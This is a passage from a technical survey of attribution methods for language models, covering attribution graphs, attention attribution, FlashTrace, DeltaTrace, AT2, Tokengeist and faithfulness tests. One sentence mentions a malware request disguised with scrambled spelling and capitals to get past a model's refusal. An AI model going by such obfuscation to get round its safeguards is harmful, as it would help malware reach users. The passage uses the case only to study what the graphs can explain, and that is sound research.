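Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the paths from source to target that run through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads without passing through another feature. Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards "say Austin". The edge between them is then 3. If "say a capital" contributes 2 and an error term contributes −1, "say Austin" receives a total input of 4, and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

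These sums are exact only while everything else stays fixed. If we change "Texas" in Claude itself, the attention weights, the divisors and the gap between the transcoder and the real MLPs can all change too. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model that needs testing.

### Pruning and testing the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled edges along each path from a node to the output, and add up these products to get the node's influence. Suppose the logit for "Austin" receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another, so their shares are 75 and 25 per cent. If the first feature gets 60 per cent of its input from "Dallas", that path adds 45 per cent to the influence of "Dallas". The second feature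 counts as influential even though it lowers the logit, because the signs are ignored.

With the default settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves about one in 500 edges. The pruned graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The International Advanced Security Group (IA". It accounts for 87 per cent of the inputs to its important nodes when it has 236 nodes, 70 per cent with 55 nodes and 58 per cent with 27.

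To test a graph, researchers typically reverse the sign of a group of features and measure how later features and the answer change. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

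A broader test switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is encouraging, but the tests also hold attention weights fixed, which almost guarantees that the direct edges will look right. The tests are more informative about whether the effects then spread to further features and to the answer as the graph predicts.

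Those longer chains are less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the replacement model for that prompt, with the attention weights fixed in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Some interventions changed the model's answer only when they set features to several times their normal strength or to large negative values. One reason may be that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

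### What the graph leaves out

The largest transcoders had a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes in the graph represent the part the transcoders fail to reconstruct. These nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what caused them.

Small gaps add up along a path. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", features and tokens supply 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, features and tokens still supply 78 per cent of the input to those nodes, but the share of influence traced to the prompt falls to 37 per cent because the paths are longer and contain more gaps.

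Error nodes can make a graph much less informative on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The other large gap is that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Claude continues the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it leaves out the likely reason for them, which is that an attention head attends to a word that previously followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph shows information arriving from option B but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen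 and colleagues give no percentage for how much of a typical answer depends on this missing step, but they describe the graphs as essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

The graph shows only active features, so it can miss explanations that depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress features for declining to answer. When the model invents an answer, part of the explanation may be that the features for declining were inactive. A cross-layer transcoder can also oversimplify the mechanism. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version merges the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides how the features reinforce each other.

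Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is informal and depends on what they considered satisfying. They say their published examples are the successes, and that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Attributing attention patterns to features

Both the queries and the keys come from the residual stream, so if we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a head's raw attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

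raw score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (feature i at the query position) × (feature j at the key position) × (the head's weight for that pair)

Constants and errors add more terms. In the Sally example, the largest term might pair a feature for "this word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". Neither feature has that effect alone, so a list of single features can't describe it. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and pair of positions.

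*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses interactions between features to explain attention patterns and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for features directly in the queries and keys. It studies heads that pick out items of a given category and features that bind related items together. The raw attention score is linear in the query, so one can add up the contributions of the known features and see how much of the score remains unexplained.

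Explaining a raw score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax computes the weight from the scores at other positions too. A raw score of 5 gives a weight of about 0.99 if the only other score is 0, but 0.5 if the other score is also 5. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that models spread some attention patterns over several heads, in which case explaining one head at a time could be misleading.

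### Why edges cost more than nodes

One backward pass from the logit can score every node in an attribution graph, but not the edges. An edge measures the effect of one node on another, so finding what contributed to the "Texas" node requires a backward pass that starts there.

Edge attribution patching, described in the previous section, needs only one backward pass because it scores a direct connection through the residual stream by its effect on the final target, using vectors that are already available. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an edge measures the effect on another feature, and it can pass through several attention heads in sequence to reach a different position.

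They therefore run one backward pass for each active feature. At 235 features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features and up to 2.8 million pairs. To save time, the software can start from the output and trace back only from the features that seem most influential so far.

Training the dictionary is a separate cost, which each model incurs once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate it for two open models:

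| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOPs | Hours on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

With 100 active features per token, a full graph for a ten-token prompt takes about 1,000 backward passes. On the smaller model, at 2*N* FLOPs per token, those passes take about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, so training the dictionary takes as much compute as drawing roughly 10 million such graphs. But doubling the length of a prompt doubles both the number of features and the compute per pass, so a full graph takes four times as much compute. At 1,000 tokens, training takes only as much compute as about 1,000 full graphs.

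A dictionary that many people share needs to be trained only once. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws these graphs for popular open models. The library needs transcoders that are already trained. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

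A dictionary may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a circuit can be sparse even when its parts are ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues agree that graphs of neurons can be useful, but in their tests transcoder features were considerably easier to interpret than neurons, even after they discarded weak activations.

### Graphs without a dictionary

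Tan and colleagues drew graphs for long prompts by using coarser nodes. Each node is the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position, and they computed the scores with AttnLRP. For a prompt of *n* tokens, finding all the edges into one layer would normally take *n* backward passes, one for each receiving node.

They reduce this to about *n*/*B* by processing *B* nodes together. The software makes *B* copies of the earlier layer's vectors and sends relevance back from a different node in each copy. With 1,508 tokens and a batch of 8, that means 189 passes instead of 1,508. Their timings on an A100 GPU with Qwen3-0.6B, in seconds, were:

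| Prompt length | 1 at a time | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

Batching saves time by using parts of the GPU that would otherwise be idle. It doesn't reduce the total arithmetic, because each pass does *B* times as much. A long prompt already keeps the GPU busy, so batching helps less. At 1,508 tokens, a batch of 16 was slower than a batch of 8. Memory use also grows with batch size, from 89 to 1,290 megabytes for the longest prompt.

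Information flow routes, a method that Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, need no backward passes at all. The nodes are again the vectors at each layer and position. After one forward pass, the method starts at the final prediction and works backwards, keeping only the edges that matter most. Each vector *y* is a sum of parts, and a part *z* gets a score for how close it comes to the whole:

closeness = max(0, ‖*y*‖ − ‖*y* − *z*‖)

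The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method then scales the scores to add up to 1. In the toy model, *y* is 7 and its parts are 6 and 1, so their shares are 6/7 and 1/7. If the parts were 9 and −2, the first would get a share of 1 and the second a share of 0.

This takes much less compute than patching and needs no counterfactual prompt. But the scores have no sign, so the graph can't show evidence against an answer. They also measure contributions to a vector rather than to a chosen logit, so they don't depend on the target, as with attention rollout. Like Anthropic's graphs, the routes treat the attention weights as fixed.

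### What attribution found about real failures

Tan and colleagues used their method on the benchmark failures described earlier, again contrasting the wrong token with a better one. They first checked the input scores for the prompt, then looked at the graph if those scores explained nothing. The input scores were enough to explain most of the failures in following instructions, writing code and using tools. They did not explain 23 of the 57 failures from the instruction, coding and mathematics benchmarks. A substantial share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

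The most common failure pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas, and Qwen3-0.6B began, "In the land of thy golden halls,". The word "commas" should have counted strongly against the comma but had little weight, though it did count against the comma in the larger Qwen3-4B. Other failures came from giving too much weight to an irrelevant token. In a coding task, the model had to list the even digits between *a* and *b*, regardless of which was larger. It began the range with *a* instead of the smaller of the two, and a stray "(a" in the function's definition had a high score.

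To check the input scores, they masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Size of gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The scores identified tokens that the wrong choice depended on. But the test didn't require the model to choose the right token instead, and the comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so we don't know how often masking two random tokens would also have changed the wrong choice.

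Larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the instruction-following errors made by the smallest one. The instructions counted against the wrong token in the larger models but not in the smallest, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Some shift in the scores is expected, because they divide up a logit difference that had moved towards the better token. The stronger evidence is that the instructions account for part of the shift, since it could have occurred elsewhere in the prompt.

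The graphs were less useful for sorting failures into types. Among the 23 cases that input scores couldn't explain, how relevance built up over the layers was almost unrelated to where it came from. In one mathematics failure, most of the relevance came from the start-of-text marker and very little from the preceding reasoning. This suggests a built-in preference for the wrong token, but it doesn't identify the calculation that went wrong.

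Deciding whether a set of scores explains a failure also takes judgement. Two people classified the results for Tan and colleagues. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 71 per cent of the instruction-following cases, 50 per cent of the mathematics cases and 47 per cent of the coding cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88 per cent of the coding cases; Tan and colleagues do not report a second figure for the other two groups.

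## Attributing long answers and long prompts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. This makes most of the methods covered so far slower. It also makes their scores less informative, because the answer may depend on the prompt only through text that the model wrote itself.

### Why one token at a time fails

Many attribution methods explain one output token. The obvious way to explain a longer answer is to run the method once per token and average the scores, so a 5,000-token answer takes 5,000 runs. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Integrated Gradients takes more than ten hours for an output of that length.

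Some methods avoid this repetition. A single backward pass can start from the sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, and leave-one-out also scores a whole answer at once. Methods that trace vectors or attention back from one position have to start again for every token in the answer.

The other problem is that the model's own earlier words receive credit that would otherwise go to the prompt. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain answers by Qwen3-8B on a task that required following variable assignments through a text. The model's own reasoning received about 80 per cent of the credit, rising to over 90 per cent as the reasoning got longer. The top-ranked tenth of prompt tokens contained 26 per cent of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly, but less than 10 per cent when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, so they don't show how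 common the problem is.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

Suppose an answer draws 0.8 of its support from a reasoning step and 0.2 directly from the prompt, and the step draws all of its support from one sentence of the prompt. Direct scoring gives the prompt 0.2. Tracing also passes the step's 0.8 back to that sentence, so the prompt's total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0.

If the shares at every step add up to 1, all the credit must eventually reach the prompt, so the total of 1.0 doesn't show that the trace is right. Tracing is useful for how it divides the credit within the prompt. If the direct 0.2 belongs to an instruction about formatting, direct scoring ranks that instruction first, while tracing ranks the sentence behind the reasoning first.

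With several steps, we multiply the shares along each path from the prompt to the answer, then add the products. In an example with two reasoning steps, the answer gets 0.2 of its support directly from the prompt and 0.8 from the later step. If half of the later step's support comes from the prompt and half from the earlier step, which relies wholly on the prompt, the prompt's total share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.0.

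Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph of this kind and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to models that reason about images. Its method computes one matrix of scores between tokens and reuses it to explain every generated token.

Tracing requires scores for the reasoning as well as the answer. A method that can explain only one token at a time has to run separately for each token, so the amount of compute becomes a problem again.

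### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, explains a whole span of tokens together. It uses the closeness measure from information flow routes, which scores a part of a vector by how much smaller the vector would be without it. The method has six steps:

1. Run the model once on the prompt, reasoning and answer, and keep its internal vectors and attention weights.
2. In each layer, add up the vectors at all the answer's positions to get one target vector.
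3. For each earlier token, add up the attention weights it receives from the answer's positions, and multiply its value vector by the total.
4. Score each result by its closeness to the target vector, then combine the scores across heads and layers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the reasoning as the target, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first round.
6. Multiply the second round's prompt scores by the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first round, and add them to the first round's prompt scores.

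Most of the time saved comes from the third step. If three answer tokens attend to "Dallas" with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the software multiplies the value vector for "Dallas" once, by their sum, 0.9, instead of three times. For a span of *M* tokens and a model of width *d*, this reduces the work for each earlier token from about *M* × *d* operations to about *M* + *d*. With 5,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the number of operations falls from about 20 million to about 9,000.

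FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds to explain a span of 5,000 tokens. Information flow routes, the fastest alternative in that test, took more than 38 minutes. This speed advantage depends on a long output. On questions with 4,096-token contexts, where the answers were presumably short, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and AttnLRP took 2.6 seconds.

The evidence that the extra round of tracing helps is weaker than the evidence that the method is fast. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, Pan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring prompt tokens and measured how much of the output's probability remained, so lower scores are better. The score was 0.127 with no extra rounds, 0.128 with one and 0.130 with two. They describe the first extra round as a significant improvement, but on this dataset only a second measure improved, from 0.209 to 0.205. Tracing every reasoning token separately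 scored 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

FlashTrace shares two limits with information flow routes. Its scores have no sign, and it takes the attention weights as given. Adding up the target vectors can also hide an effect that points in opposite directions at two positions. Pan and colleagues warn that the method works poorly when many tokens each supply a little evidence, and that it can give formatting tokens too much credit.

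### DeltaTrace

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the reasoning in the target instead of tracing through it. This is the approach mentioned earlier, in which the target is the whole response and only prompt tokens can receive credit.

DeltaTrace and FlashTrace measure slightly different things. If a sentence in the prompt led the model into a long digression that had no bearing on its answer, DeltaTrace could give that sentence a high score. FlashTrace should give it a low score, because the answer depends little on the digression.

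DeltaTrace works like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and the stored response, and add up the log-probabilities of all the response's tokens.
2. Replace the prompt tokens under study with end-of-sequence markers, keep the same response, and compute the total again. The difference between the totals is the amount to divide.
3. Work backwards through the network, using the slope between each operation's values in the two runs in place of its gradient.
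4. For each prompt token, multiply the resulting slopes by the change in its embedding, and add up the products.

The third step uses a secant slope, which is the actual change in output divided by the change in input. For the earlier function M(a) = a³, the gradient at a = 1 is 3, but the secant slope between 1 and 2 is 7, which gives the true change exactly. Saturation also causes no error in the total. For y = min(x, 1), the secant slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so x gets the full score of 1.

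For a product, the slope for one factor is the average of the other factor's values in the two runs. In the toy model, suppose all three inputs are zero in the reference run. The slope for x1 is then the average of x2's two values, 0 and 3, which is 1.5, so x1 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. x2 also scores 3, and x3 scores 1. A similar rule for the softmax reproduces the actual change in every attention weight, so DeltaTrace accounts for changes in where the model attends.

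The scores are signed and always add up to the measured difference. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. If masking lowers the log-probability by 8, for example, three sentences might score 7, 3 and −2.

The division still depends on a convention. With a reference of zero, the product rule is the same equal split that AttnLRP uses, so the scores again depend on the order in which the network multiplies.

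#### Linear attention

Some recent models replace most of their attention blocks with linear attention, which has no matrix of weights between tokens. Gated DeltaNet, the version DeltaTrace supports, carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. At each token, one gate controls how much of the old memory to keep. The layer then looks up what the memory holds under the token's key, and a second gate controls how far to correct it towards the token's value. Finally, the layer uses a query to read from the updated memory.

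DeltaTrace traces credit back from each reading by passing slopes through the memory updates to the keys, values and gates of earlier tokens. Each update involves products, so the method again has to divide joint effects. Suppose a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the memory it multiplies rises from 2 to 4. The amount kept rises from 1 to 3.6. The memory gets credit for 1.0 of the 2.6 increase if it changes first and 1.8 if the gate changes first. Averaging the two orders gives 1.4 to the memory and 1.2 to the gate. DeltaTrace runs two such calculations over each layer's whole sequence of updates and averages the results.

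#### Time, memory and accuracy

A complete attribution takes two forward passes and one backward pass. DeltaTrace recomputes activations one layer at a time and processes attention in small blocks, so its extra memory grows linearly with text length. The computation for ordinary attention still grows with the square of that length.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on 16 prompts with Qwen3-8B. DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used at most 21.5 gigabytes. Both memory figures include the model's weights.

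They tested accuracy on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. Six of the 13 tasks hide "needles", sentences that give a number for a named key, among unrelated text. The table shows how much of this evidence each method placed in its top 10 per cent of tokens, along with the deletion score described above, for which lower is better:

| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
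|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, 2 keys | 46.3% | 67.2% | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Needles, 4 keys | 39.6% | 47.2% | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Needles, 8 keys | 7.7% | 13.6% | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Needles, 2 values of one key | 53.5% | 77.8% | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Needles, 4 values of one key | 49.4% | 56.8% | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Needles, 8 values of one key | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| MATH (competition problems) | not applicable | not applicable | 0.349 | 0.232 |
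| MoreHopQA | not applicable | not applicable | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the needle evidence. But FlashTrace had the better deletion score on the three tasks with several keys, so finding more of the needles did not mean finding the tokens whose masking lowered the response's probability most. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on ten of the 13 tasks. The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens with the same marker that DeltaTrace uses and measures the probability of the full response, which is the quantity DeltaTrace divides up.

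On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary and linear attention, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on nine of the 13 tasks. It also ranked all the supporting facts highly enough for 46 of 48 HotpotQA questions, compared with 28 for FlashTrace.

Older methods did surprisingly well in some of these tests. On one variable-tracking task, Pan and colleagues found that AttnLRP placed 21 per cent of the evidence in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 70 per cent for FlashTrace. Liang and colleagues got 83 per cent for AttnLRP and 72 per cent for FlashTrace. The reversal may be because Liang and colleagues explained only the answer tokens and ranked only the tokens in the passage, which suggests that details of the test can matter more than the choice of method.

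### Learning which attention heads to trust

Another way to reduce the cost is to do the expensive work once for each model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how far to rely on each attention head:

1. Collect a set of training prompts with the model's answers.
2. Remove random parts of each prompt and measure how the probability of the answer changes.
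3. Learn one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts those changes.
4. For a new answer, read each head's attention to each part of the prompt, multiply by the learned coefficients and add up the results.

Suppose one head has a coefficient of 2 and another has 0. The first gives sentence A an attention weight of 0.3 and sentence B 0.1, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads' weights ranks B first, by 0.45 to 0.20. AT2 ranks A first, by 0.6 to 0.2, because the second head's attention did not predict the effects of removal in training.

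Attention heads differ in which parts of a prompt they attend to. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football player's field goals, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to apparently unrelated words.

ContextCite also learns from random removals, but it needs new ones for each answer, whereas AT2 needs none after training. If training AT2 took a hypothetical 32,000 forward passes and ContextCite took 32 per answer, AT2 would start to save compute after about 1,000 answers. In the researchers' tests, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that remove text for every example, and several times more efficient. Using AT2 to discard unimportant parts of the context also improved models' answers to HotpotQA questions.

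AT2 has also been used to find which of a model's written thoughts a final response depends on. This links the response only to the thoughts, so finding the source in the prompt requires tracing those thoughts back to it. AT2 uses the same coefficients for every prompt, so it could misjudge a head that matters only for an unusual task. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* extends the approach to models that reason about images by learning to estimate the effects of image regions from attention.

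### Tracing sources through an agent's conversation

An agent's answer may depend on something a user wrote many turns earlier, which the agent has since looked up, summarised or combined with other information. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) describe an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. This claim depends on the agent's earlier decision about eligibility, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record. A single round of attribution gave its highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

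Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Their method, Tokengeist, works backwards through the turns of a conversation:

1. Use any attribution method to score the sentences that came before the claim.
2. Give each turn the score of its best sentence, and select the top three turns.
3. Stop at any turn that a user wrote or that contains system instructions.
4. If the agent wrote the turn, repeat the process to explain that turn.
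5. If the turn is a tool's output, move to the agent's turn that called the tool and continue from there.
6. At each turn, keep only links that score at least 85 per cent as much as the strongest one.

The fifth step is necessary because an outside program wrote the tool's output, so the model's attention can't explain it. Tokengeist adds a fixed link from that output to the call, then traces where the call's details came from. In the airline example, this leads from the insurance record to the user ID the customer gave in the third turn. The trace explains why the agent looked up that record but not why the record contains what it does. If the database is wrong, someone still has to check the tool's output.

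Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on conversations from two existing benchmarks. These are results for the harder one, TauBench, with Qwen2.5-7B reading the attention. The score for links combines how many of the right links a method found with how many of its links were right, and 100 is perfect:

| Scoring method | Links, one round | Links, Tokengeist | Original sources found, one round | Original sources found, Tokengeist |
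|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 20.6 | 55.0 | 16.0% | 88.5% |
| AT2 | 19.1 | 62.8 | 23.3% | 89.3% |
| Text similarity | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8% | 76.5% |

The last row shows that tracing can find most of the original sources without any information from inside a model. Finding the links between turns depends much more on the scoring method. AT2's learned coefficients helped here, but with Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than average attention, scoring 40.3 on links compared with 52.5.

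These tests don't directly measure what caused the agent's words. Language models made the reference graphs, although people checked samples and settled some disagreements. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in TauBench, so the attention came from a different model reading the transcript afterwards. Tracing still helped when models explained conversations they had generated themselves. With Llama and average attention, the score for links rose from 32.1 to 58.7 on the TauBench targets that could be tested this way.

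Most paths ended early, and the graphs for TauBench averaged about 18 turns, although following three turns at each of eight steps could reach 6,561 turns at the last step alone. Tracing took about 1.2 seconds per claim with average attention and 70 seconds with ContextCite, which has to rerun the model on altered text at every turn.

### When the software never stores the attention weights

FlashTrace, AT2 and Tokengeist's attention-based versions all read attention weights, but the fastest software doesn't store them. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, the full attention matrices for a 10,000-token text hold about 100 billion weights, which take up about 205 gigabytes at two bytes each. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on GPUs, avoids storing these matrices. It computes the weights for one small block at a time, adds their contribution to a running total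 and discards them. The output is the same apart from rounding, but there is no complete matrix for an attribution method to read.

The simplest solution is to switch to slower software that stores every weight, which is practical only for short texts. Other implementations recompute the weights they need:

- **Only the relevant rows.** Tang and colleagues save the vectors between layers and use them to recompute the queries and keys. They then calculate attention only from the tokens they want to explain. For a 50-token claim in a 10,000-token conversation, that is 200 times fewer weights than the full matrix.
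- **One layer at a time.** FlashTrace can recompute each layer's weights when it needs them and then discard them. On Qwen3-4B with 2,048 tokens, this reduced peak memory from 35.4 to 13.4 gibibytes and took 42 per cent longer.
- **One block at a time.** DeltaTrace recomputes the weights for both runs in small blocks. It first goes through the blocks to collect the totals that the softmax rule needs, then goes through them again to compute the slopes.

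Ordinary gradients don't have this problem, because FlashAttention includes its own backward pass, which recomputes the attention weights in blocks. AttnLRP should be able to use this backward pass too, because its rules for attention amount to halving the ordinary gradient for the values and quartering the gradients for the queries and keys, and neither step requires the attention weights.

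## Checking whether the scores are faithful

Nobody knows the true scores for a real prompt, so researchers test whether changing a token or attention head with a higher score moves the target more than changing one with a lower score. Most comparisons between methods so far use such tests, and which method does best can depend on how the test is designed.

### Removal curves

The usual test for input tokens works like this:

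1. Score the tokens with the method under test.
2. Remove the token with the highest score, run the model and record the target.
3. Remove the next highest as well, and continue until no tokens are left.
4. Go back to the full prompt and repeat the process, starting with the lowest score.
5. Plot both sets of results against the number of tokens removed, and measure the area between the two curves.

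Suppose a method ranks four tokens of the Dallas prompt in the order "Dallas", "capital", "state", "Fact". These are invented logits for "Austin":

| Tokens removed | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The area between the curves is 14. A worse method might rank the same tokens "capital", "Fact", "Dallas", "state". Removing them in that order gives logits of 12, 9, 9, 5 and 4, and the reverse order gives 12, 11, 7, 7 and 4. The gaps are 2, −2 and 2, so the area is only 2. Random rankings average an area of zero. A negative area means that the tokens ranked lowest mattered more than those ranked highest. In the tests that Achtibat and colleagues ran on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP did best and plain attention rollout scored −3.49.

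The area depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. Scores of 4, 3, 1 and 0 give the same area as scores of 100, 3, 1 and 0, so a good result doesn't show that "Dallas" contributed 4.

Using two curves reduces the distortion caused by testing the model on text with missing words. Such text is unlike anything in training, so the model may become less confident whichever words are missing. If this lowers the logit by an extra 1 at each removal, the first curve falls faster and the method looks better than it is. But the second curve falls by the same amount, so the area between them stays at 14.

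This works only if removing any token does the same damage to the text. Removing some words disrupts a sentence more than removing others, and the result also depends on what replaces the token, as it did for "never" in the earlier film review. Once most of the tokens are gone, both curves may reflect how the model handles fragments rather than how it processed the original prompt.

The test also favours methods that remove tokens the same way it does. A method that scores tokens by replacing them with a mask token has already measured part of what a mask-token test measures. In the extreme case, someone could try all 24 orders of the four tokens, using the test's own baseline and target, and keep the best. That order would always get the top score, partly by exploiting quirks in how the model reacts to mask tokens. Repeating the test with a replacement that none of the methods used makes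 the comparison fairer.

### Tests that remove words at random

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. It treats each token's score, which must be between 0 and 1, as a probability. To test sufficiency, the software keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. The closer the model's output stays to the original, the better the result. To test comprehensiveness, the software instead sets each embedding to zero with that probability, and a larger change in the output is better. Both results are relative to the change in output when every embedding is zero.

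In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method can do well on this test despite a poor ranking if its scores are high on average, because it keeps more words and the output stays closer to the original. High scores also help with comprehensiveness, because the method then removes more words.

Their correction raises every score to a power, which they choose separately for each method so that the average score equals a fixed share π. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.04. The first method would keep 1.4 words on average and the second 0.68. To keep half the words, we square the first pair, which gives 0.64 and 0.36, and take the square root of the second pair, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both methods now keep one word on average, and neither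 ranking has changed. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

They compared eight methods on film reviews before and after the correction. The uncorrected results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the corrected ones are for that model and Mistral-7B. This is how five of the methods placed on sufficiency:

| Method | Words kept before correction | Place before correction | Place after correction, depending on the model |
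|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3 or 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 3 | 4 or 7 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 1 or 2 |

Before the correction, random numbers ranked above every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan developed themselves. After the correction, random numbers ranked last, and the two methods that had ranked lowest moved to the top.

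The corrected test for comprehensiveness is less convincing. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets on both models, but on one model it led the next method by only 0.520 to 0.517. Random scores still beat at least two real methods on average for each model, and for one model they came first on a set of short film reviews. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

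The test can also hold the attention weights at their original values while removing words. It then measures only the effect of losing the words' content, which suits methods that also hold the weights fixed. If a method does well on this version but badly on the ordinary one, the words it misses may affect the output through the attention weights.

### Finding a needle in a long prompt

Another approach is to write a prompt whose important tokens are known in advance. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a short message in a long, irrelevant passage. One message gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and the prompt ends by asking for the password. Hagazin is an invented place, so the model can't know the answer from training. After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers measured how much of the total score fell on the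 irrelevant passage instead of the message, the question and the system prompt.

All seven existing methods they tested put most of the score in the wrong place, and longer passages made this worse. These are the misplaced shares for some of the methods on Mistral-7B, along with the researchers' own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO):

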